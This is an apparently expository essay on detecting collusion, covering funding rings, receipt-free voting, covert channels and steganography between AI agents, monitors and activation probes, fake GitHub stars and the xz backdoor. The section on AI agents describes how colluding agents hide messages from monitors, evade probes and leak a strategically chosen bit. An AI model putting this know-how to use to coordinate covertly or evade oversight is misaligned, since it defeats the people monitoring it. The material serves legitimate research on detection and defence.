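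| Ten separate groups of 25 strangers, each giving 4 dollars to one of ten projects | 24,000 | 12,000 |

The rule is very effective against a ring that puts in large sums. It cannot distinguish a small ring from 25 strangers who make identical donations, and the ring still collects 1,200 dollars after putting in 100. A ring of k accounts can extract almost k(k − 1)M from one project, so doubling the ring from 25 accounts to 50 raises the limit from 2,400 dollars to 9,800. The fund therefore still needs to check identities.

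The sincere community loses most, as its projects together receive less than a fifth of what the separate groups' projects receive for the same donations. In the discussion below the proposal, one reader mentioned people who care about climate change and support every project on it. Buterin accepted that the rule treats strong shared preferences less generously, but replied that close-knit groups already have other ways to cooperate and so need the subsidy less. That argument is reasonable for a wealthy club, but less persuasive for patients with a rare disease who live far apart and all donate to the same few research projects.

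Another reader pointed out that two conspirators could avoid the discount by never donating to the same project and instead persuading innocent people to support their fake projects. Buterin doubted that any funding rule could prevent this, since the deceived donors would look just like people who benefited.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, treat connections between donors as a normal feature of society. They argue that quadratic funding ran into trouble on a real crowdfunding platform because its model treats people as isolated and selfish, and they propose a connection-oriented version. With either approach, the fund doesn't have to accuse anyone, but a project can still lose money because of who its supporters are.

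### Ballots that leave no proof

Secrecy can prevent some bribery without detection. When voters declared their choices aloud or used ballots that party agents could recognise, someone who bought a vote could check that he had got it. The secret ballot, which Australian colonies introduced in the 1850s, lets a voter take the money and vote as she likes, so a buyer has much less reason to pay her. He can still pay his opponents' supporters to stay at home, because he can see who turns up.

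Ballot secrecy must be compulsory for voters as well as protect them, because a voter who can photograph her ballot can sell her vote and use the photograph as proof. A voting system is receipt-free if a voter cannot prove how she voted even when she wants to.

This is difficult to achieve online, where voters also want to check that the system recorded their votes correctly. Suppose an election publishes each vote in encrypted form. In a toy version, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, and the public numbers are 5 and 8. A yes vote is encoded as 2 and a no vote as 3.

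1. A voter picks a random number, 3. She calculates 5³, which leaves 10, and 8³, which leaves 6. To vote yes she multiplies 6 by 2 and gets 12. Her encrypted vote is the pair (10, 12).
2. If the election publishes this pair, she can sell her vote by revealing her random number. The buyer repeats the calculation with 2 and gets the same pair. A no vote would have given (10, 18).
3. To prevent this, she sends the pair privately to an official, who picks another random number, 4, and multiplies the pair by 5⁴ and 8⁴, which leave 4 and 2. The election publishes the result, (17, 1).

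The published pair still decodes to yes with the election's secret key, but the voter does not know the official's number, so she cannot prove what the pair contains. She could show the buyer (10, 18) and claim to have voted no. As with blind signatures, real systems use far larger numbers. The official also gives her a proof that he has not changed her vote. The proof is designed so that she could have forged it herself, so it cannot convince anyone else.

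A fund could adapt a related system, Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), which Buterin proposed in 2019. Donors deposit money publicly but send encrypted instructions for dividing it among projects. A donor signs her instructions with a digital key, which she can secretly replace at any time. If she shows a briber a message signed with her old key, he can't tell whether it still counts. An operator decrypts the messages and publishes the totals, with a mathematical proof that they are correct.

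The operator can see how each donor divided her money, so he could sell that information to a briber. A donor also loses the protection if she hands over her account before setting up her own key. A briber can also do without individual receipts by promising each of the 25 friends 10 dollars if the project's total reaches a certain amount. One friend might take the reward without donating, but in a group that small, one missing donation could leave the total short and everyone unpaid.

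Secret ballots also don't stop the owner who controls all 25 accounts herself. She already knows how they voted, and the secrecy keeps the public from seeing that they all voted the same way.

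## Detecting secret coordination between AI agents

AI agents that work together usually have to send each other messages, so the company running them can't prevent collusion by forbidding communication, but it can read the messages. Simmons described the weakness of this approach in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape, and the warden lets them write to each other only if he can read every letter, so they must hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

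Lampson posed a related problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives confidential data to someone else's program. The program's owner must not learn the data but needs a copy of the customer's bill. If the program calculates the bill, it can hide information in the exact amount, for example by making the number of cents odd or even. The bill is then a covert channel, a way of passing information that the monitor does not recognise as communication.

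Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that the customer could close this channel by calculating the bill herself and letting the owner accept or reject it. But Lampson doubted that anyone could close every channel in even a moderately complicated system, and suggested reducing the capacity of the channels that remain.

### Messages that look exactly like innocent ones

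Cryptographers have shown that two language models with a shared secret can hide information in text that has exactly the same probability distribution as innocent text. Because the distributions are identical, a monitor that reads only the messages can do no better than chance at detecting the hidden information.

This perfect concealment requires a secret key that the monitor lacks and a receiver that can at least partly reproduce the probabilities with which the sender chooses its words. Some weaker methods need no key in advance if the messages contain enough randomness, but they are guaranteed to evade only monitors with realistic computing power. Both guarantees assume that the monitor reads messages without changing them. According to Schroeder de Witt, no known method reliably survives a monitor that deliberately alters the messages it passes on.

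To limit hidden signals, a company could reword every message before delivering it. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which rewording limited hidden information to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. In another, codes optimised to survive rewording still delivered a single bit more than 90% of the time. Rewording also preserves any signal that depends on a message's content, such as whether an agent mentions buyers or stock.

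Many codes will be imperfect, and researchers usually measure how well a monitor detects them by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the monitor gives a random case of collusion a higher score than a random honest case, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two colluders score 9 and 4 and three honest agents score 5, 3 and 1, the colluder scores higher in five of the six pairs of a colluder and an honest agent, so the AUROC is 0.83. A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm. In this example, any threshold that catches both colluders also flags an honest agent.

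If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between innocent and coded messages is at most ε nats, a monitor that reads only messages satisfies

AUROC ≤ ½ + √(ε/2)

With a divergence of 0.005 nats, the AUROC can't exceed 0.55.

### Who reacts to the wording

Denamganaï proposes a test of how recipients react to a message. If the message contains a code, the agent it is meant for should react to the exact wording, while an agent that doesn't know the code should react only to the meaning.

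The test used a simulated market where three sellers and three buyers traded for ten hours. Each unit was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer. Each seller could send one message an hour, which the other sellers read at the start of the next hour. The language model DeepSeek v4-flash controlled every trader.

In the markets with a code, two sellers, A and B, have a private instruction that B should keep its price if A's message begins with S and lower it if the message begins with L. A's messages come from a script of eight short remarks, each with an S version and an L version that mean the same thing. The script chooses the letters at random whether or not there is a code. A's messages therefore have the same distribution in both cases, and no monitor that reads only those messages can tell the cases apart.

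After the markets had run, Denamganaï sampled 40 hours from each kind of market and replayed everything B had read, changing only the wording of A's latest message. Denamganaï ran the same test on an outsider, a fresh copy of B's model that had B's role, B's last price and the public history, but not the private instruction or B's own notes, which mentioned the code. Denamganaï collected five replies to each version and recorded whether the agent lowered, kept, raised or withdrew its price.

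The total variation distance between the replies to the two versions measures how much an agent reacts to wording. If B lowers its price in all five replies to the original message, but lowers it in only one of five replies to the reworded message and keeps it the same in the other four, the distance is 0.8. If the outsider raises its price in every reply to both versions, its distance is zero, and the gap between partner and outsider is 0.8. A model's replies vary even when its input doesn't, so Denamganaï subtracts the distance between two sets of replies to the unchanged message.

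The table gives the results for ten markets of each kind and the verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model that read the messages for signs of collusion.

| Market | Gap between partner and outsider (95% interval) | Flagged from A's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
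| Shared reward, A openly states its plan | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and a code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, and A openly states a plan | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) when they agree, 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) when they conflict | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The gap is large when there is a code and close to zero otherwise. The gap comes from the partner, since rewording hardly affected the outsider. The outsider reacted slightly when A openly stated a plan, so it was not simply ignoring A.

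Neither message reader was useful. The one given only A's messages never found collusion, even when A announced what it would do. The one given every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion, because the other sellers talked openly about price floors. It flagged fewer of the markets with a code, and it never identified A and B as the colluders. A competition authority might well want to know about sellers who discuss price floors, so some of those alarms may reflect a problem with the label "no collusion" more than a mistake by the reader.

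The test detects use of a private channel, which is not the same as collusion. It finds nothing when two sellers share a reward and send neutral messages, and it would also miss pricing models that keep prices high without any messages. But two honest agents with a harmless shorthand might produce a gap.

Some codes would also escape detection. If A mentioned buyers to mean "keep" and stock to mean "lower", rewording the message would preserve the signal and B would behave as before. If all copies of a model share a convention, the outsider will also follow it and the gap will shrink. Colluders who expect the test could authenticate their messages, so that B would know when somebody had altered one.

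This was also an easy case, because the researcher supplied the code and the script made A use it. Anyone able to replay B's input could have read the instruction there. The test would be more useful for finding a convention that agents had developed without writing it down, but the experiment did not include one. The test also requires the company to store everything its agents read, although a program could do the replays and report only the gap.

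### Monitoring agents that belong to someone else

A marketplace can't replay the private inputs of agents that belong to its customers. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designs a monitor for this situation. An example is a procurement platform where agents from competing suppliers secretly agree who will win each round. The monitor sees only the agents' messages, their timing and the requests they make to software tools, and it may not see all of those. It looks for five kinds of evidence:

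- Over many rounds, what an agent writes helps to predict who wins.
- The real pairing of agents with outcomes stands out from pairings made by shuffling the agents' identities.
- The choice of words departs from what is normal in that setting.
- The timing of messages or actions has an unusual pattern.
- The sequence or content of tool requests has an unusual pattern.

The monitor combines the five kinds of evidence into one score and sets its threshold on honest runs, so that no more than 1% or 0.1% of them should cause a false alarm. Colluders would have to hide all five at once. Ghanem plans to test the monitor against colluders that keep rewriting their code to lower the monitor's score, but has not yet reported any measurements. The paper's result tables contain placeholder numbers, so the monitor's recall is unknown.

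Pinsker's inequality still limits the recall of any such monitor. With a divergence of 0.005 nats between honest and collusive behaviour and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall can't exceed 6%. If the monitor sees a random quarter of the colluders' messages, and each message contributes to the divergence independently, the limit falls to 3.5%. Colluders can keep the divergence small by sending very little, and choosing the winner of an auction takes only a few bits. Ghanem also expects colluders to gain from spreading one hidden message over several sessions, because a monitor that starts over each session never collects enough evidence.

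Another approach is to ignore the messages and examine the result. Nakamura and colleagues did this in 2026 with Colosseum, a framework for auditing agents that are supposed to cooperate. It measures collusion by regret, which is how far the result falls short of a better one. If a group of agents could have earned 100 points for their employer but earned 80, the regret is 20. Ghanem expects this to work well when collusion visibly distorts the outcome, and less well when the outcome hardly changes. A shortfall is also weak evidence of collusion by itself, because honest agents can plan badly.

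### What activation probes detect

A company that runs all the agents itself can examine their activations. Activation probes had already had some success in detecting deception by a single model. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) extended them to groups of agents in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, partly because agents can open communication channels nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did during an attack on the company Hugging Face.

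In the NARCBench benchmark, committees of four agents choose between two options. In half the runs, some of the agents first agree in a private channel to push the committee towards the worse option. A probe trained on these committees learns the direction in activation space that best separates colluders from honest agents, and each agent's score is its position along that direction. To get one score for the group, a monitor can take the highest individual score, or subtract the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. If the agents score 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 0, the first rule gives 3 and the second 2.5.

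Rose and colleagues then tried the probes on a blackjack game in which one player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through casual conversation. The agents invented a new code for each of 20 sets of hands. The best method on each of four models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, although the probes had been trained only on the committee task. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples from the committee task, caught 11 of the 20.

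These figures are impressive, but they somewhat overstate how well the probes would work in practice. No scoring rule was best in every setting, so a company would have to choose one without knowing which would work. The probes also transferred only partially to collusion that arose without instructions. This limitation matters because transcripts may be little help in detecting such collusion. In one setting where it arose, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

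Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, identified a more basic problem. In the committee task, all the colluders and none of the honest agents had been instructed to collude, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. They therefore added agents that received the same instruction and invitation, plus a note saying that they had decided not to collude. These agents refused in the private channel, like a friend who turns down the project owner's offer of 10 dollars.

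A probe built to NARCBench's recipe did not distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that looks for activations that differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

They next trained their own probe, including refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but it might have done so by recognising the refusal note. To test this, they removed the instruction, the note and the private messages, and had the model process the same public messages again. Apart from what it had written itself, each agent now had the same context as an honest one. The AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80, in a second task, where agents reviewed code, and with two other models.

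Some of the fall may be because the probe was never trained on contexts without the instruction. But another comparison, which left the instruction in place, also suggests that the probe mainly detects the instruction. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 59% of the runs in which colluders received the instruction but never acted on it.

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it; 1,802 joined the scheme and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices can't succeed by recognising the instruction, because every agent received it. The table compares this probe with the earlier one.

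| Test | Probe trained on instructed colluders and refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers, full context (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders against refusers, instruction removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that freely joined against those that freely refused (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Collusion attempts caught at 1% false positives (recall) | 86% | 45% |

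The modest score of 0.73 suggests that an agent's activations contain some trace of its decision even after the instruction is gone. The 45% recall comes from the best of several versions Mohsin and Rahman tried, and the plain version caught 19%. Training on more agents that had joined did not help. The worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private.

The version that catches 45% of colluding committees has an AUROC of 0.91, but that figure overstates how useful it would be in practice. If 100 of 10,000 committees colluded, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 99, so 69% of its alarms would be false.

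Mohsin and Rahman found two other ways that tests can make a monitor look better than it is. NARCBench scores committees after they have voted, when the result reveals the colluders. A simple rule that flags any committee with a vote for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990 at that point, but detects nothing before the vote. Comparisons with transcript readers can also be misleading, because in 57% of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote. In those attempts, the readers do poorly mostly because they lack evidence.

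A probe that recognises instructions can still be useful when the company doesn't know what its agents have been told, for instance because an attacker has slipped an instruction into their input. It may also detect goals that no instruction mentions. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, and the instruction-based probe separated these agents from ones trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. But its old threshold no longer worked, because it flagged 21% of the runs with honestly trained agents as well as every run with the hidden goal.

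Agents can also behave differently if they know about the probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, recall fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade it, recall fell to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but agents trained to evade the probe, rather than just told to, might be much better at it.

### When one bit is enough

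A company that can't reliably detect hidden messages might follow Lampson's advice and limit how much information those messages can carry, but Schroeder de Witt argues that this doesn't necessarily limit the harm they can do.

Suppose the customer's confidential data is a medical file of a million bits, and each bill can leak one bit. An ordinary program that leaks by accident doesn't select which bit it leaks, so a single bill will probably reveal nothing of interest. An AI agent trying to help the program's owner can leak the most important bit, such as whether the customer has a particular illness.

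The agent and the owner don't have to use the channel to agree on which fact the bit represents. If both know that the illness is the most valuable thing in the file, and each expects the other to know it, they may choose it independently, just as two people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place might both go to the main railway station. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models often converged on the same choice in games of this kind. He has no measurements of agents leaking data this way, so the argument concerns the worst case and not how often it happens.

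He also states when a limit on leakage does still limit harm. At least one of these must be true:

1. The sender is not strategic, so it won't pick out the most damaging fact.
2. The sender and receiver have too little shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
3. The channel can carry less information than the most harmful fact contains.

The third condition is easy to meet when harm requires a lot of data. A thief who needs an entire archive of engineering designs gains almost nothing from one bit per bill. The condition is much harder to meet when the harm depends on a yes-or-no fact. If half of all customers have the illness, the fact contains one bit. If only 1% have it, the fact contains about 0.08 bits on average, so the company would have to close the channel almost completely.

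From facts like these, Schroeder de Witt concludes that security has to address what agents can achieve together using whatever they still manage to communicate. For example, a company might require human approval for large trades, so that two trading agents could not move much money through a hidden signal alone.

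## Detecting contributions made only to be counted

Colluding agents need a way to coordinate, but one person can gain money or influence alone by building an impressive record. Many organisations pay or trust people according to how much they have contributed, which gives some people a reason to contribute only to improve their record.

Suppose a charity pays volunteers to translate a software manual and counts the pages each one finishes. One volunteer reports ten pages he never translated. Another runs ten pages through a poor translation program and submits text that nobody can follow. A third translates ten pages well because she hopes the charity will give her the password to its website, which she plans to use for fraud.

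The charity can expose the first volunteer by asking to see the pages. If the work, such as an hour of advice, leaves nothing to see, the charity needs a witness the volunteer doesn't control, since a friend or an invented client would back him up.

The second volunteer's pages exist, so a log of submissions supports his claim, but a reader who knows the language will soon see that the pages are useless. *Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes a group version of this abuse, in which real, separate people build on and endorse each other's worthless work.

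The third volunteer's pages are as good as an honest translator's, so the charity can't detect her plan by examining them. It would need other evidence, such as a message in which she describes the plan. Even without such evidence, it can protect itself by not treating good translations as a reason to hand over the password.

### Why recommendations are hard to score

Large projects can't inspect everything, so they often ask participants to recommend each other and use a reputation function to turn the recommendations into scores. The function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of recommendations, so that swapping two people's names swaps their scores. This seems fair, because nobody starts with an advantage. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, is symmetric.

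Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a symmetric ranking function cannot stop people from improving their rank by inventing identities, unless the function ranks everyone equally. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, adds that this holds even if each person can invent only one fake identity.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are real programmers. Ana fixes a bug for Ben, who vouches for her. Cal does nothing useful, but he invents Dee and then Eve to vouch for him.

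| Recommendations so far | Result under a symmetric function |
|---|---|
| Ben for Ana | Ana can outrank Cal |
| Ben for Ana, Dee for Cal | Ana and Cal must have the same score |
| Ben for Ana, Dee and Eve for Cal | Cal outranks Ana if a second recommendation raises a score |

The tie in the second row is unavoidable because swapping Ana with Cal and Ben with Dee leaves the list of recommendations unchanged. The general proof applies the same argument to a whole community. Cal invents a copy of everyone in it, including the most respected member, and a symmetric function has to give each copy the same score as the original.

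The function can avoid this by starting from a person designated as trusted, as SybilRank does. If that person is Ben and only chains of recommendations that begin with him count, Ana gets credit and Cal gets none, because no chain from Ben reaches Dee or Eve. Honest newcomers without connections again lose out.

One function of this kind treats recommendations as pipes of different widths and scores people by how much trust can flow to them from Ben. Loiseau explains that people can't raise their own scores under this rule by inventing identities, but they can still improve their rank by lowering someone else's score. Suppose Ben's recommendation gives Ana 5 units, and Fay gets 3 units from Ben and another 5 through Ana, for 8 in total. If Ana withdraws her recommendation of Fay, Fay falls to 3 and Ana outranks her. Ranking people by their shortest chain from Ben prevents this too, because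 Ana's recommendations don't affect the rank of anyone who is closer to Ben than she is.

### When people can spend their reputation

In some communities, such as file-sharing networks, members do work for each other and their scores fall when they receive help. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, point out that invented identities are more valuable there than in web ranking, where someone who invents websites that link to her real one doesn't care how the invented sites rank. In a work exchange, every invented member with a good score can ask for help without lowering the inventor's own score.

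Suppose Cal now does 10 hours of real work for Ben and then falsely reports that Dee and Eve have each done 10 hours for him. Ben scores people by how much work has flowed from them to him, directly or through others, minus how much has flowed back, and he helps anyone with a positive score. Dee's supposed work for Cal and Cal's real work for Ben form a chain from Dee to Ben, so Dee scores 10. Eve scores 10 in the same way, and Cal keeps his own 10. Cal can therefore collect 30 hours of help for 10 hours of work, and every further identity he invents gets him another 10.

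Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that any exchange has this weakness if it meets four reasonable conditions. The exchange must treat names as interchangeable, ignore members who have neither given nor received work, give nobody a reason to misreport, and let one favourable report raise a stranger's score. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found an error in the proof, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. The proof assumed that the attack took no work, but Cal had to work for Ben before Ben would believe him. Stannat and colleagues repaired the result by also assuming that a second invented worker doesn't lower the first one's score. Cal's gains can then grow without limit while he does only 10 hours of work himself.

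Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, show that an exchange can limit the damage by restricting how far trust passes from one person to another. In their scheme, every hour that Ben spends on Dee or Eve uses up some of the credit that Cal's work gave to his recommendations. Cal's invented members can then get at most 10 hours in total. Cal can still claim 10 hours himself, so he gets at most 20 hours for the 10 he worked, however many people he invents.

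The exchange could remove even this gain by deducting Dee's hours from Cal's own score. But it would also deduct them if Dee were real and had honestly worked for Cal, so Cal would do better not to report her work. Seuken and Parkes prove that an exchange can't fully protect itself against invented members, make honest reporting safe and let trust pass even to one stranger all at once, though it can do any two of them.

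An exchange can also recalculate each score several times, leaving out each possible group of up to K members in turn, and use the lowest result. Seuken and Parkes prove that this prevents unlimited gains from up to K invented members, provided that nobody can influence others' scores without doing some work. In the vouching example, setting K to 2 removes Dee and Eve's support for Cal, but it also removes Ben's support for Ana. If members meet at random, the chance of having K reports about someone falls exponentially as K grows.

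*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* instead proposes a protocol that limits the damage each dishonest user can do. A credit network goes further by making members pay for whatever the people they vouch for consume. Cal would gain nothing by vouching for Dee, since he would pay for her help himself. But this works only if other members already trust Cal to pay.

### What fake stars achieved on GitHub

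A GitHub star count is a simple symmetric function, because each star adds one regardless of who gives it. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) introduces a detector called StarScout and applies it to 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

StarScout looks for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single project, takes at most one other action there on the same day, and never does anything else on GitHub. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which each project received stars from 25 or more of the accounts within 30 days. Sellers of stars tend to produce this second pattern because they reuse accounts and promise quick delivery. A seller might avoid detection by spreading each order over several months, but would then appeal less to customers who want stars quickly.

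The first pattern yielded 1.06 million suspected fake stars and the second 4.93 million. Some were on popular projects that probably hadn't bought any, since fake accounts may star well-known projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only projects where more than 10% of all stars were suspected fakes and where, in at least one month, there were more than 50 suspected stars and they made up over half of that month's total. This left 3.81 million stars on the 18,617 projects mentioned earlier.

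To estimate recall, the researchers used a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. StarScout found 688 of the campaign's 847 projects (81%) and 76% of its accounts. The researchers had no direct way to measure how many flags were right, so they checked how many flagged projects and accounts had disappeared from GitHub.

| | Flagged by StarScout | Random comparison group |
|---|---|---|
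| Projects deleted | 90% | 5% |
| Accounts deleted | 57% | 4% |

The difference is large but is only indirect evidence, because GitHub may have removed many of the projects for spreading malware or pirated software, whether or not their stars were fake. He and colleagues do not think their flags justify punishment without private evidence, such as the accounts' internet addresses. Even if 99% of the flagged projects had bought stars, about 180 would still be flagged wrongly.

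About 84% of flagged projects were active for less than ten days, which is too short to build a reputation. The deleted ones were often named as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, so many were probably meant to trick people into downloading malware. Only 78 flagged projects appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending lists, though the archive covered just five programming languages.

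Projects that survived longer seem to have gained little from fake stars. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the following month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the association for fake stars became slightly negative. This doesn't prove that buying stars drives people away, because an inexperienced owner might both buy stars and run a project that nobody wants.

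He et al. suggest that GitHub display signs of real use more prominently. Of the 738 published packages they linked to flagged projects, 70% had no other open-source packages depending on them. Someone could fake dependent packages too, but a developer choosing software would still learn more from who uses it than from who has starred it.

### Bug reports and code written by AI

Anyone can now use a language model to produce work that looks valuable until an expert examines it. This is a serious problem for open-source projects, which invite strangers to report faults and submit pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The reviewers are often volunteers.

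In 2019, the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, began paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the security team usually worked on each report, for half an hour to three hours each. If three people spend an hour each on every report and 5% of reports are real, the team spends 57 person-hours on false reports for every real flaw.

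In January 2026 Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the rewards would stop at the end of the month. The programme had paid more than 100,000 dollars for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, but the share of reports that proved correct had fallen from over 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. He wanted to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. People could still report flaws but would not be paid for them.

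Pull requests caused similar trouble. Rémi Verschelde, who helps run the game engine Godot, said in February 2026 that dealing with AI-written submissions was draining and demoralising for its maintainers. Steve Ruiz of the drawing software tldraw announced in January that his project would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. Some of the code he had received was carefully written but addressed problems that did not exist, because it was based on poor task descriptions that his own AI tool had written.

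These accounts come from people who had to deal with the worst submissions, so they are little help in estimating how many good contributions also came from AI. Stenberg himself praised a long list of possible faults that the researcher Joshua Rogers had found with AI tools in 2025, and the list led to dozens of fixes in curl. In April 2026 he said that junk had largely given way to a flood of reports, many of them very good.

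Even a perfect detector of AI authorship would therefore not show whether a contribution is useful. It would reject Rogers's findings and accept a worthless report that someone wrote by hand. A rule that contributors must disclose their use of AI can help reviewers decide what to check, but people who send junk have little reason to obey it.

Limiting newcomers saves reviewers more time. In February 2026 GitHub began letting projects disable pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators. The same month Mitchell Hashimoto, creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that lets projects turn away people no trusted member has vouched for. Since trust starts with the maintainers, inventing Dee and Eve wouldn't help Cal. But these limits also turn away capable strangers, and an open-source project needs some strangers to become regular contributors.

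A project could also ask for a deposit and return it if the report is sound. This deters people who send hundreds of careless reports more than it deters someone with one good finding, provided reviewers judge reliably. Stenberg considered the idea in 2025 but thought it would be hostile for an open project and awkward to administer. Even a small deposit could exclude a student without a bank card.

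Testing the contribution is the better response where it is practical. A project can require a bug report to include a demonstration that makes the current version fail. It can then run the demonstration on an isolated computer before anyone reads the explanation. An invented crash log won't pass, because the project produces its own log. Automated tests can also reject code that doesn't work.

When a project can check a contribution's value directly, it does not need to know the contributor's motive. A real security flaw is worth fixing whether the person who found it wanted money, a line on her CV or a safer internet, and a false report wastes just as much time when its author meant well.

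The value of some contributions takes a lot of work to check. Code can pass every test and still be so badly organised that the project struggles with it for years, so somebody has to read it. Some real security flaws are hard to demonstrate. Projects can reasonably use contributors' past work to decide whose submissions to read first, but it is much riskier to use it to decide whose submissions no longer need checking.

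### The xz backdoor

The attack on xz, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, exploited that kind of trust. For years, Lasse Collin had maintained xz largely alone and unpaid. According to Russ Cox's timeline of the attack, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a first small improvement in October 2021 and kept contributing.

In 2022 several other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan was already doing much of the work, and was publishing new versions by March 2023. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key take control of affected computers remotely.

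Jia Tan's public record showed more than two years of contributions, most of which seem to have been useful. Jia Tan was a sensible choice as a maintainer, judging by that work. A check for manufactured activity would have found little wrong, because the activity was real and a reviewer could have confirmed its value.

The record could not show what Jia Tan intended to do with the position. Even in hindsight, it doesn't show whether the attack was the aim from the beginning, or whether one person or several used the account. The accounts that pressed Collin had almost no other public history, which now looks suspicious, but a real user annoyed by slow progress may also sign up just to complain.

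The project's public code history was also incomplete, since part of the backdoor appeared only in the packaged release. Comparing the two could have revealed the discrepancy without anyone guessing at Jia Tan's motives. Requiring a second person to approve each release might also have helped, although a small volunteer project may have nobody else with the time.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while testing the performance of PostgreSQL, a database he works on. He noticed that remote logins to his computer were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He also remembered some odd error messages from earlier tests, and he traced the problem to xz. He published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that most organisations use.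 Freund had not been investigating Jia Tan, and he said the discovery had required a lot of coincidences.

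## Inferring intentions in people and in AI agents

Jia Tan's useful work on xz revealed nothing about any plan to misuse it. Governments and employers have long tried to detect such plans by watching people for signs of guilt or questioning them with a lie detector. A monitor can also read an AI agent's chain of thought. This is usually better evidence of intentions than a person's nervous expression, but it can be incomplete, and training can make it misleading.

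### Screening people

From 2007, officers of the US Transportation Security Administration watched airport passengers for behaviour that might indicate stress, fear or deception, and picked some out for extra questions and searches. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the programme in *Aviation Security* (2013), by which time it had cost about $900 million. GAO found no adequate evidence that officers could identify dangerous passengers this way, and recommended limiting the programme's funding.

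GAO cited reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people judge deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), one of the largest such reviews, Bond and DePaulo calculated that people recognised 47% of lies but also mistook 39% of true statements for lies. The TSA officers also differed in how often they referred passengers for extra screening, from none to as many as 26 in 160 hours of work.

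The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, rejected the recommendation. Its own 2011 study had found that officers picked out high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. GAO considered the study inconclusive because of weaknesses in its design. The study also defined "high-risk" passengers as those caught with things such as forged documents or banned items, so it could not show that officers recognised terrorists.

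A polygraph records bodily signs such as breathing, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers questions. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council concluded that when investigators ask about a particular incident, the polygraph can distinguish lies from truth well above chance, though far from perfectly. Screening employees is harder because there is no known incident to ask about. The Council illustrated the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. It assumed a test with an AUROC of 0.90, which is probably better than real screening achieves.

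| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Other employees who fail | Spies who pass | Other employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, the employer has to investigate about 200 innocent people for every spy it catches, while with the second, most of the spies go undetected.

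Innocent people fail polygraph tests partly because the machine measures arousal, which may come from anxiety about a false accusation. A spy can also practise disguising her responses. The Council accepted that a polygraph may deter spies or prompt confessions if employees believe in it, but this doesn't make its results more accurate.

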